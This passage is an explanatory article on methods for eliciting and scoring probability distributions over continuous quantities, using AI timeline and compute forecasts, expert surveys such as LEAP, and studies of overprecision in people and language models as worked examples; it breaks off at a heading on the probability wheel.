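# Eliciting Probability Distributions over Continuous Quantities, with AI Timelines and Compute Needs as Test Cases

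## What a distribution over a date or a number says, and how it is scored

Expert elicitation means asking a person what they know about an uncertain quantity and recording it as probabilities. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1960s, largely because a Bayesian model, which starts from a stated belief and revises it as data come in, needs a source for that belief. According to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), an analyst usually interviews an expert and converts the answers into a probability distribution. The paper's definition of elicitation includes the analyst's calculations as well as the interview.

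AI forecasters use these methods for quantities such as the year in which a capability will arrive or the amount of computation that training a system will take. Both lie on a continuous scale, so a single probability gives little information about either. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of some capability by 2050 may put most of that 40% in the next five years or in the late 2040s, and may or may not think the capability likely by 2060. A probability distribution gives this information because it assigns a probability to every stretch of the scale. Hardly anyone can state a whole curve at once, so analysts ask a handful of questions and build the curve from the answers. They disagree over which questions to ask. Some name a probability and ask for the year, while others name a year and ask for the probability, have the forecaster divide the range into equally likely parts, or ask about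 the components of the quantity and compute its distribution from those. Some critics think nobody should ask for a single precise distribution at all.

Several large projects collect forecasts of this kind about AI. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors report on it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and AI milestones and trying to persuade one another. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which *Artificial General Intelligence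 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. Metaculus is a public forecasting website with more than 24,000 questions and 3.9 million predictions.

### Reading one forecast

In Wave 8 of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the organisers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote in the same post gives a different definition, with "top human performance" as the bar.) Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will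 agree that AGI exists, and then said when this would happen, if it happens. The median expert answered 80% to the first question. The median answers to the second were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The highlights of the next two survey waves contain no new AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the wave that closed on 10 June in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the one that closed on 7 July in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Some opinion has moved since the spring, however. Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* describes many people re-evaluating their timelines after a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

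The three dates are points on a cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The curve reaches 25% in 2039, so 2039 is the 25% quantile, or lower quartile. The median is 2050, which means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before that year as after it. The middle half of the probability lies between the lower and upper quartiles, 2039 and 2065, with a quarter on each side.

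A density is the slope of the cumulative curve, which shows how fast probability accumulates. In this forecast, a quarter of the probability falls in the 11 years between 2039 and 2050, or about 2.3 percentage points a year. The next quarter covers 15 years, at 1.7 points a year, and the last covers the 35 years to 2100, at 0.7, so the forecast has a long right tail. These rates are averages over long periods. To get a smooth density, an analyst must choose a curve to fit through the points.

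Forecasts of a number work the same way. In Wave 10, the median expert expected economic growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. A cumulative distribution gives the probability that the quantity is at or below each value, so 10% growth is the 90% quantile of this forecast.

### When the event may never happen

The LEAP dates hold only on the condition that the event occurs before 2100. A reader who quotes them as "experts expect AGI by 2050" has dropped the other answer, the 20% chance that it does not. The two parts combine by multiplication. If p is the probability that the event happens at all within the horizon, and G(t) the probability that it has happened by year t given that it does, then the overall probability is

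F(t) = p × G(t)

With p at 0.8, the figures become:

| By | Given the event before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is therefore later than 2050. It is the date when 0.8 × G(t) reaches 50%, so G(t) must reach 62.5%, halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation puts that at 2057 or 2058. The shift grows quickly as p falls. At p = 0.6 the overall median is the 83% quantile of the conditional curve, and below p = 0.5 there is no median year within the horizon. The average date is undefined if "never" has even a small probability.

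"Never" is also shorthand here for the missing 20%, which covers AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that does not arrive, and a future in which the technology exists but most panelists refuse to call it AGI. The last outcome is possible because the question is resolved by panel opinion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* is part of a dispute over this practice in another LEAP item.

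The correction is larger for less likely events. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Assuming such an event happens by then, experts gave a 25% probability that it happens by 2031 and 50% by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall probabilities of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so reading the 50% figure alone would greatly overstate the chance of such an event by 2035.

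### The median expert is nobody in particular

These multiplications combine the median answers to two separate questions, 80% and 2050, as if one expert had given both, though different people may have given them. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 50%, and the chance of its coming by 2050, given that it does come before 2100, at 30%, 90% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall probabilities for 2050 are 27%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 27%, and none of the three holds both median views. The 20%, 40% and 60% in the table are therefore approximations, and checking their accuracy would require the individual answers.

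The ends of the interval from 2039 to 2065 are the experts' median answers for the 25% and 75% quantiles, so its width reflects a typical expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts across all LEAP questions to each person's own uncertainty and roughly half to disagreement between people. A distribution that averaged the experts' curves would therefore be wider than the published quartiles imply.

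When one person gives all the quantiles, they belong to a single distribution. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a blogger's probabilities for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says the remaining 25% is mainly an allowance for being fundamentally wrong. His figures aren't conditional on AGI arriving, and his definition is less demanding than LEAP's, so the gap between his median of 2034 and the panel's 2050 reflects different questions as well as different opinions.

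### Calibration and sharpness

Kiefer (2016) points out in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* that nobody ever observes a quantile. We observe only the year in which an event happens. If AGI arrived in 2035, an expert who had given it a 25% chance by 2039 would have been neither right nor wrong.

A forecaster is calibrated when, over many forecasts, stated probabilities match frequencies, so that half of the outcomes fall inside the 50% intervals and a quarter fall at or below the 25% quantiles. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who issues the historical range of July temperatures as the forecast for every day in July will be well calibrated but of little help to anyone planning for a particular day. These forecasts lack sharpness, which is how concentrated the distribution is. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, and overconfident forecasts are sharp too, so a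 narrow interval is trustworthy only if the forecaster's past intervals have contained the outcome about as often as stated.

Calibration is hard to check for AI timelines because the LEAP question will produce one outcome at most. Pooling forecasts of many AI milestones helps less than pooling forecasts of as many independent events, since a general speed-up in the field would bring most of the milestones forward together and the forecasts would all err in the same direction.

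### Four scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number. The rules below are losses, so lower is better. All of them are proper, which means that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe.

Pinball loss applies to a single quantile. For a stated quantile q at probability τ, and an outcome x,

loss = τ × (x − q) if x is at or above q
loss = (1 − τ) × (q − x) if x is below q

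At the median the two weights are equal, so the loss is half the distance between q and the outcome. At the 25% quantile, each year the outcome falls below q adds three times as much loss as each year above it, because the outcome should fall below q only a quarter of the time. If the arrival year is 2035, a 25% quantile of 2039 is four years too late and has a loss of 0.75 × 4 = 3. The median of 2050 has a loss of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, and the 75% quantile of 2065 has a loss of 0.25 × 30 = 7.5.

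Forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their true quantile as q. Moving q one year later adds 1 − τ to the loss if the outcome lies below q and subtracts τ if it lies above. The expected increase and decrease balance where the forecaster's probability of an outcome below q is τ, which is the definition of the quantile. Kiefer proves the same result with a derivative and also shows why quantiles need their own scoring rule. If an analyst fixes the probability and then pays the expert by an ordinary rule for scoring probabilities, the expert does best by naming one end of the possible range, whatever he or she believes.

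The interval score judges a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the interval, or zero if x is inside)

An interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is larger for more confident intervals. Each year of miss adds 4 points for a 50% interval and 20 for a 90% interval. The LEAP 50% interval is 26 years wide and 2035 falls four years before it starts, so the score is 26 + 4 × 4 = 42. The score also equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, here 4 × (3 + 7.5), where α is the probability left outside the interval.

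| Year of arrival | Loss on 2039 (25%) | Loss on 2050 (50%) | Loss on 2065 (75%) | 50% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 42 |
| 2050 | 2.75 | 0 | 3.75 | 26 |
| 2080 | 10.25 | 15 | 11.25 | 86 |

A forecaster with a narrower interval, from 2045 to 2055, would score 10 if the year were 2050, much better than the panel, and 50 if it were 2035, somewhat worse than the panel.

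Whole distributions need a score that looks at every value. Matheson and Winkler, in a 1976 paper that Kiefer cites, proposed treating each value on the scale as a yes-or-no question and adding up the scores. With squared error and equal weights this gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{x ≤ t})² dt

Here 1{x ≤ t} is 1 once the event has happened and 0 before, so the score measures the gap between the forecast curve and a step at the true year. Probability placed near the outcome improves the score, even if it misses the exact year. If the conditional LEAP points are joined by straight lines, from 0% in 2026 to 100% in 2100, the CRPS for an arrival in 2035 is about 9.8 years. A single-year forecast of 2050 would have a CRPS equal to its absolute error, 15 years, so the panel's spread would have improved its score.

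The logarithmic score is −ln f(x), the negative logarithm of the density at the outcome, so probability placed on other values, even nearby ones, earns no credit. On the same straight-line curve, the density is 0.019 per year in 2035, for a score of 3.95, and 0.007 in 2080, for a score of 4.94. A forecaster who gave 2035 zero density receives an infinite loss if that is the year, so the rule severely penalizes tails that are too thin. Because the score uses the density at a single point, it also depends heavily on how an analyst filled in the curve between the stated points.

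An analyst can score a conditional date only if the event occurs. Applying the CRPS to the overall curve, which stops at 80%, avoids this problem. Over the years from 2026 to 2100, that curve would score about 15 if AGI arrived in 2035 and about 22 if it had not arrived by the end of the century. Matheson and Winkler's version also allows unequal weights, so an analyst could count only the years that have already passed and get a first score before 2100. For example, if 2039 ended without AGI, the curve's 20% probability of arrival by then would add a loss of 0.2², or 0.04.

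The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score. Someone who dislikes risk may shade a report to avoid a bad score, and Kiefer offers a payment scheme that removes this motive. The expert names a value between 0 and 1 for a quantile, such as the 25% quantile, and the analyst then draws a random threshold. If the threshold is above the expert's value, the expert wins a fixed prize when the outcome is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is not above that value, the expert gets a lottery ticket with a 25% chance of the same prize. The first bet is better than the ticket exactly when the threshold exceeds the expert's true quantile, so naming that quantile always secures the better bet. Because both bets offer the same prize, the expert's attitude to risk doesn't affect which is better. The first bet can't be settled until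 the outcome is known, so for a date in the 2060s both parties may have to wait decades.

### Why compute goes on a logarithmic scale

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, varies by many powers of ten, and people's uncertainty about it is typically a factor, such as ten or a thousand. Suppose two forecasters give medians of 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP for a system that turns out to need 10²⁸. Each is wrong by a factor of 100, but in raw FLOP the second error is a hundred times the first. Pinball loss or CRPS on that scale would therefore penalize overestimates far more than underestimates by the same factor. On a scale of powers of ten, both medians are off by two and each loses 1 point. Kiefer's proof still applies on this scale because it holds for any increasing transformation of the quantity.

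Quantiles convert directly between the linear and logarithmic scales, so the logarithm of the median is the median of the logarithms, but means do not. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, the median is 10³⁰ FLOP. The mean is about 5 × 10³² FLOP, more than 500 times as large, because almost all of it comes from values near the top of the range.

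## Naming a probability and asking for the value: quantiles and intervals

The LEAP panelists answered fixed-probability questions, in which the analyst names a probability and the forecaster supplies the value. Asking for a central 80% interval works the same way, because its ends are the 10% and 90% quantiles.

People who use this method argue first that it reduces anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes an experiment he ran in ten of his training courses. He asked for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had called themselves Muslim in the 2011 census, and for the probability that more than 2 million had. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million first gave higher average probabilities on both questions. O'Hagan admits that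 the participants were not a proper random sample, but the pattern held in every course with one exception. A fixed-probability question contains no value to anchor on, which O'Hagan says is why the leading protocols all ask individual experts for quantiles.

An analyst who prepares bins also has to decide where they begin and end, which can cut off part of a forecaster's view. If the top compute bin is "above 10³⁰ FLOP", a forecaster whose median is 10³³ FLOP can say only that the top bin is likely. A quantile question lets the same forecaster answer 10³³ FLOP, or the year 2300 for a date, and make the tails as long as they think they should be.

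The method also needs only three to five numbers to fit a curve, and people seem able to judge those numbers. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, describes experiments in which people looked at samples of numbers and estimated their averages. When the sample was highly skewed, estimates of the median were still reasonably accurate, but estimates of the mean were biased towards the median. This evidence is indirect, because experts forecasting AI have no sample to look at.

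### The Sheffield quartile protocol

O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of templates and software for interviewing experts, and released a new version of the software in April 2026. O'Hagan illustrates SHELF with a workshop he led in 2014, where five experts forecast how the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 would change by 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of relevant evidence, and began the forecast at 2:15 p.m.

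Each expert first privately writes down a lower and an upper plausible limit, such that a value outside them would be very surprising. The facilitator then asks the experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their limits. Experts who would believe the report should widen their limits. This step makes experts think about the whole range before settling on a central value. The limits have no exact probability attached, and the analyst does not normally fit the curve to them.

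The expert next gives a median. The two limits may act as anchors, but they pull in opposite directions, so O'Hagan expects their effects largely to cancel. Then come the quartiles. The expert chooses the lower quartile so that the quantity is as likely to fall below it as between it and the median, and chooses the upper quartile in the same way on the other side. (The next section takes up this kind of equal splitting as a method in its own right.)

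The last step is feedback. In Dstl's example, an expert estimating a percentage gives limits of 0 and 100%, a median of 30%, and quartiles of 20% and 35%. The facilitator checks these by asking whether the ranges 0–20, 20–30, 30–35 and 35–100 seem equally likely, or whether the expert would be equally happy to bet £10 on either of two neighbouring ranges. The software then fits a normal curve with a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of 11%. Its 5% and 95% points are about 11% and 47%, and the facilitator asks why the true value is unlikely to lie beyond them. The expert has given no probabilities for the tails, so this conversation is the main check on them. The curve also differs slightly from the expert's answers because it is symmetrical, with quartiles near 22% and 36%, whereas the expert put the lower quartile twice as far from the median as the upper one.

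Dstl recommends eliciting the median by asking for the "most likely" value, to avoid confusing the expert. This is risky for AI dates because the most likely value is the peak of the density, which comes before the median in a distribution with a long right tail. An expert who took the question literally would give too early a year, though checking that all four ranges are equally likely should reveal the mistake.

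When several experts take part, they then discuss their answers and agree on a group distribution. At that stage the facilitator may name values and ask for probabilities. SHELF does not allow this in the private round, because the experts would anchor on the named values.

### The four-step question

Many experts find quantiles hard to think about. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, count the need to teach statistical concepts among the obstacles to direct questions about probabilities, and an expert who answers by email has no facilitator to help. The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", uses a question designed for such people. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out its four steps:

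1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the interval from lowest to highest contains the truth?

The extremes come first so that experts consider the evidence for unusual values before they can anchor on a best guess. The question asks for "plausible" limits to discourage uninformatively wide ones. Experts usually have to state a confidence between 50% and 100%, because a lower figure would mean they think the truth is probably outside their own interval, and few people who give such a figure believe that. The four-step question is a hybrid because the expert chooses both the values and the probability attached to them.

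Intervals with different confidence levels are hard to compare, so the analyst rescales them to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and target level S, the new limits are

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C
upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert gives 2029 as the lowest plausible year for some AI capability, 2060 as the highest, and 2038 as the best guess, and is 60% confident that the interval contains the true year. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60. The nine years below the best guess become 12 and the 22 years above it become about 29, so the new interval runs from 2026 to 2067. If the interview takes place late in 2026, the lower limit is already in the past. The analyst would then move it up to the present, since Hemming and colleagues cut off intervals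 that extend beyond reasonable bounds.

The formula assumes that an interval's width grows in proportion to its probability, which isn't true of a normal distribution, whose tails are thin. Under a normal distribution, going from a 60% to an 80% interval multiplies the width by 1.52, and going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by 2.44. The formula gives 1.33 and 1.8, so experts who state a low confidence end up with narrower intervals than a normal distribution would give them. Hemming and colleagues defend the formula by saying that it is mainly used to draw charts for the discussion, after which experts can correct any limits that don't reflect their views. They have tried fitting curves instead and say that it made little difference to the charts. They also warn that the question wasn't designed to yield a full distribution, since it doesn't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median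 or a mode.

The discussion can matter more than the rescaling. In one of their examples, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts put it at 0.5 or less, but the outlier raised the group's mean to 10.16. After discussion, three experts revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

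*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate risks from AI. It breaks a cyberattack scenario into quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Experts give a mode and a confidence interval for each quantity, and the researchers fit curves to the answers and combine the curves by simulation. Asking for the mode specifies what "best guess" means, which the basic protocol leaves open.

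### Asking for the year

AI surveys have used fixed-probability questions for more than a decade. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups between 2012 and 2013: participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. The 549 invitations drew 170 responses. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. It asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which such a machine would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. For each probability, they chose a year from 2012 to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

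| Probability named | Median year | Mean year | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 (16.5%) |

The means are later than the medians because respondents could not name a year before 2012 but could name one almost three thousand years after it. With about 160 dated answers to the 50% question, one respondent who names 3000 instead of 2040 raises the mean by roughly six years and barely changes the median. The median is therefore the better guide to a typical respondent. The 2081 figure is the average of the years that respondents gave as their own medians, and neither column shows the average arrival date in anyone's distribution.

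Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of both columns. This makes little difference at 50%, but at 90% it removes a sixth of the sample. If we count those 28 people as later than any date, the middle respondent is about 60% of the way up the dated answers, so the true median is probably later than 2075. Someone who ticks "never" at 90% may still expect the machine to arrive. A person who puts the chance of arrival at 85%, for example, should tick "never" at 90% and give years for 10% and 50%. It is uncertain whether respondents read the question that way, because 17.8% had selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim" on an earlier question, yet only 1.2% ticked "never" for the 10% year.

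The pooled median also depends on who replied. Participants at the two general-intelligence conferences, whom Müller and Bostrom describe as committed to that research goal, supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Their median for the 50% year was 2040, while the medians in the other three groups were 2048 or 2050.

LEAP's quartiles are easier to judge than more extreme quantiles, but they provide less information about the tails. A government that wants to know the year by which AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving can read an answer from Müller and Bostrom's survey. To get one from LEAP's published quartiles, an analyst would have to extend a curve to years before 2039 and choose its shape there.

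### Intervals that are too narrow

The main objection to fixed-probability questions is that people give intervals too narrow for the stated confidence, an error called overprecision. O'Hagan reports that in some studies as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value.

In classic experiments published as *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for quartiles and extreme quantiles of quantities that the researchers could look up. The interval between the quartiles should have contained the truth half the time but did so about a third of the time. The interval between the 1% and 99% quantiles should have missed the truth 2% of the time but missed it 43% of the time. Asking other groups for the extremes in different words barely helped. The truth fell outside the bounds 40% of the time for students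 who gave bounds they were 99.9% sure of, 47% for those who gave a "minimum" and "maximum", and 38% for those who gave "astonishingly" low and high values.

O'Hagan saw something similar when he asked course participants how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. One group first gave a time they were 95% sure the ride would not exceed, and the other first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result fits his suggestion that people have a single idea of a "very likely" range and report it whatever probability the analyst names. He therefore thinks it unwise to describe an expert's uncertainty by the 5% and 95% points, as is usual in Cooke's protocol, which weights experts by their answers to test questions.

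The Harvard results give him some support. If errors followed a normal curve centred on the forecasts, the students' quartile intervals were about 63% as wide as they needed to be, and their 98% intervals only about 34%. The quartile intervals were closer to the right width but still clearly too narrow, so SHELF and LEAP only reduce the problem.

Part of the effect may come from the test questions. O'Hagan points out that researchers who pick quantities from an almanac may unconsciously choose those with surprising values, and sensible forecasters would do badly on those. Experts may also narrow their intervals to look knowledgeable.

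Neither explanation accounts for how people judge intervals supplied to them. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found that participants were strongly overconfident when they produced intervals themselves. The overconfidence almost disappeared when participants instead stated the probability that the same intervals contained the quantity, though the questions were just as hard.

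Juslin and his colleagues explain the difference by supposing that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative. Say someone recalls n cases, and that these and the unknown quantity are independent draws from the same distribution. The unknown is then equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 gaps that the recalled cases create, including the two open ends. The chance that it falls between the smallest and the largest is

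(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The range of four recalled cases covers 60% of the distribution on average, and it takes 19 cases to cover 90%. A person who remembers four cases and offers their full range as a 90% interval will therefore be badly overprecise, even if they remember every case correctly. Judging the probability of a given interval is easier, because the share of recalled cases inside it is correct on average, even in a small sample. This explanation of overprecision is less convincing for AGI, because nobody has a stock of similar cases to recall.

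### Remedies

One remedy for overconfidence is to ask about each end of the interval separately. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) compared asking for a range with asking separately for low and high estimates, and with asking for a median as well. Separate questions reduced overconfidence, and adding the median reduced it further. People may search their memory afresh for each question, which would bring up more cases and lead them to set wider limits. Some intervals in the study were only 40% as wide as calibration required.

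The four-step question also has experts judge an interval after they produce it, which is the task that Juslin's participants did well. Hemming and colleagues concede that it seems odd to ask for a confidence level and then rescale the interval to a different one, but they justify the practice with three studies that Andrew Speirs-Bridge and others reported in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). Two of the studies involved a total of 45 health experts, and the third involved 34 ecologists and biologists. After rescaling to 80%, the intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. Two of the three studies compared the question with a version that fixed the confidence level at the start, and the four-step version did better by 0.61 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or close to zero.

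Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge gave up asking for the interval. Their method, which they introduced in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010), is called SPIES, for "subjective probability interval estimates". The forecaster sees the whole range of possible values cut into bins and gives each bin a probability, and the analyst adds up neighbouring bins to make an interval of the desired confidence. For example, a forecaster might assign these probabilities to the arrival of some AI capability:

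| Before 2030 | 2030s | 2040s | 2050s | 2060s | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% |

The four decades in the middle add up to 80%, so the 80% interval runs from 2030 to the end of 2069. In one experiment on forecasting temperatures a month ahead, ordinary 90% intervals contained the outcome about 30% of the time, while SPIES intervals contained it about 75% of the time. People who had used SPIES also gave better ordinary intervals afterwards, which suggests that considering every bin had made them take unlikely values seriously. However, SPIES again requires the analyst to choose the range and the bins, which defenders of fixed-probability questions object to.

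Practice with feedback also helps. Alpert and Raiffa told one group of students how badly they and earlier groups had done, and explained calibration to them at length. The share of true values outside the students' 98% intervals fell from 34% to 19%, which was still more than nine times the 2% target.

### Language models give narrow intervals too

Researchers have begun to put the same questions to language models, partly because experts' time is expensive. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions settled by news events between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value), at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. All the models widened their intervals when their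 estimates were less accurate, but not by enough. For most models, coverage was above 80% when the answer lay between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it exceeded 100,000. This suggests that models' intervals for training compute in raw FLOP may miss the true value too often.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much lower coverage. 95% intervals from 11 models contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. The 400 questions were about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness. They were drawn at random from valid combinations of country, trait and so on, so the low coverage can't be due to researchers choosing questions with surprising answers. The wording might explain some of it. At least one prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in survey work normally refers to sampling error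 alone, and a model that interpreted it that way would give intervals that were too narrow. Some intervals were also in the wrong place. On American health questions, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

The two groups disagree about whether more reasoning helps. Hobor and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort widened the intervals without significantly improving coverage overall. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 had its best coverage at medium effort. They also found that newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors, so these figures may understate the coverage of models released since.

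Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested several models on rough estimation problems and found that the models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time on average. They propose that a model behaves as if it sampled from the middle of its distribution and ignored the tails, which resembles Juslin's account of people.

Coverage at different confidence levels is hard to compare directly, so the last column below gives the width of the stated intervals as a share of the width needed to match the stated confidence level, again assuming normal errors centred on the forecasts. Where estimates are off-centre, as on the health questions, this calculation treats the resulting misses as if they came from intervals that were too narrow.

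| Who gave the intervals | Stated confidence | Contained the truth | Share of needed width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Alpert and Raiffa) | 50% | 33% | 63% |
| Students (Alpert and Raiffa) | 98% | 57% | 34% |
| Experts, four-step question (Speirs-Bridge and co-authors) | 80% | 68% | 78% |
| Best model (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 79% | 76% |
| Worst model (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 62% | 53% |
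| Average model (Epstein and colleagues) | 99% | 65% | 36% |
| Highest coverage (Hobor and colleagues) | 95% | 44% | 30% |
| Lowest coverage (Hobor and colleagues) | 95% | 9% | 6% |

On this measure the best models, given access to news, do about as well as experts who answer the four-step question, though the two groups faced different questions. Changing how the question is asked may help models less than it helps people. Hobor and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, OpenEstimate, on which changing the elicitation method improved models' performance only modestly.

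A statistical correction works better. In conformal prediction, the analyst takes some questions with known answers and measures how far each estimate was from the truth, in multiples of the stated interval's width. The analyst then finds the multiple that would have covered 95% of those answers and stretches the remaining intervals accordingly. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of their questions for this, and coverage on the rest came close to 95% in most cases. Epstein and colleagues reached 99% coverage with a similar correction and cut the interval score by 54%, so the wider intervals were better forecasts even with the score's penalty for width.

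The arithmetic resembles IDEA's rescaling, except that the factor comes from past errors instead of the forecaster's stated confidence. The method works only if the new questions are like the old ones. No question about the date of AGI has resolved, so an analyst would have to borrow the factor from other kinds of question. The factors implied by the models in the table range from about 1.3 to 17.

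## Splitting the range into equally likely parts

A forecaster who answers a fixed-probability question has to understand what "25% likely" means before naming a year. An analyst can avoid this by asking for comparisons instead, such as whether some AI capability is more likely to arrive before 2045 or after it. If the forecaster says "before", the analyst offers an earlier year, and keeps adjusting it until the forecaster can't say which side is more likely. That year is the median. Splitting each side in the same way gives four equally likely intervals, and the three years that divide them are the quartiles.

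The comparison can also take the form of a bet. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, Baillon (2008) calls two events exchangeable if a person doesn't mind swapping the payoffs attached to them. A forecaster who is equally happy to receive £100 if the capability arrives by 2045 or £100 if it doesn't must think the two outcomes equally likely. One of them has to happen, so the forecaster gives each a probability of one-half.

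Comparisons should suit people who know little statistics. Van Lenthe (1993), in *A blueprint of ELI*, reviewed the older research and concluded that direct questions about values or probabilities are quick and cheap but hard for such people, while choices between alternatives take longer but require almost no statistical knowledge.

### Bisection and tertiles

SHELF's quartile questions are a form of bisection in which the expert places the dividing lines. In MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, a free web version of the SHELF methods, the user sets the limits and drags lines across a coloured bar to mark the median and the quartiles. An expert with limits of 2027 and 2100 might put the median at 2045 and the quartiles at 2037 and 2060. These answers divide the range into intervals of 10, 8, 15 and 40 years, each with a quarter of the probability.

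The instructions tell users to keep the range small but be certain that the quantity will fall inside it. This is stricter than the rule in SHELF's interviews, and few people can be certain of an upper limit for an AI date.

In the tertile method, an expert divides the whole range into three intervals that seem equally likely. In Dstl's example, an expert estimating a percentage sets limits of 0 and 50% and a median of 20%, then chooses 15% and 24% as the dividing lines. Because these lines don't come from splitting the halves on either side of the median, a mistake in the median need not carry over to them. The median can also serve as a check. A third of the probability lies below 15% and half lies below 20%, so the intervals from 15% to 20% and from 20% to 24% should each hold a sixth. An expert who thinks one of these is much more likely than the other needs to move a line.

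Tertiles give less information about the tails than quartiles do, because each outer interval holds a third of the probability rather than a quarter. In Dstl's example, the top third of the probability lies between 24% and 50%, and the analyst has to choose a curve to spread it over that range.

### The probability wheel

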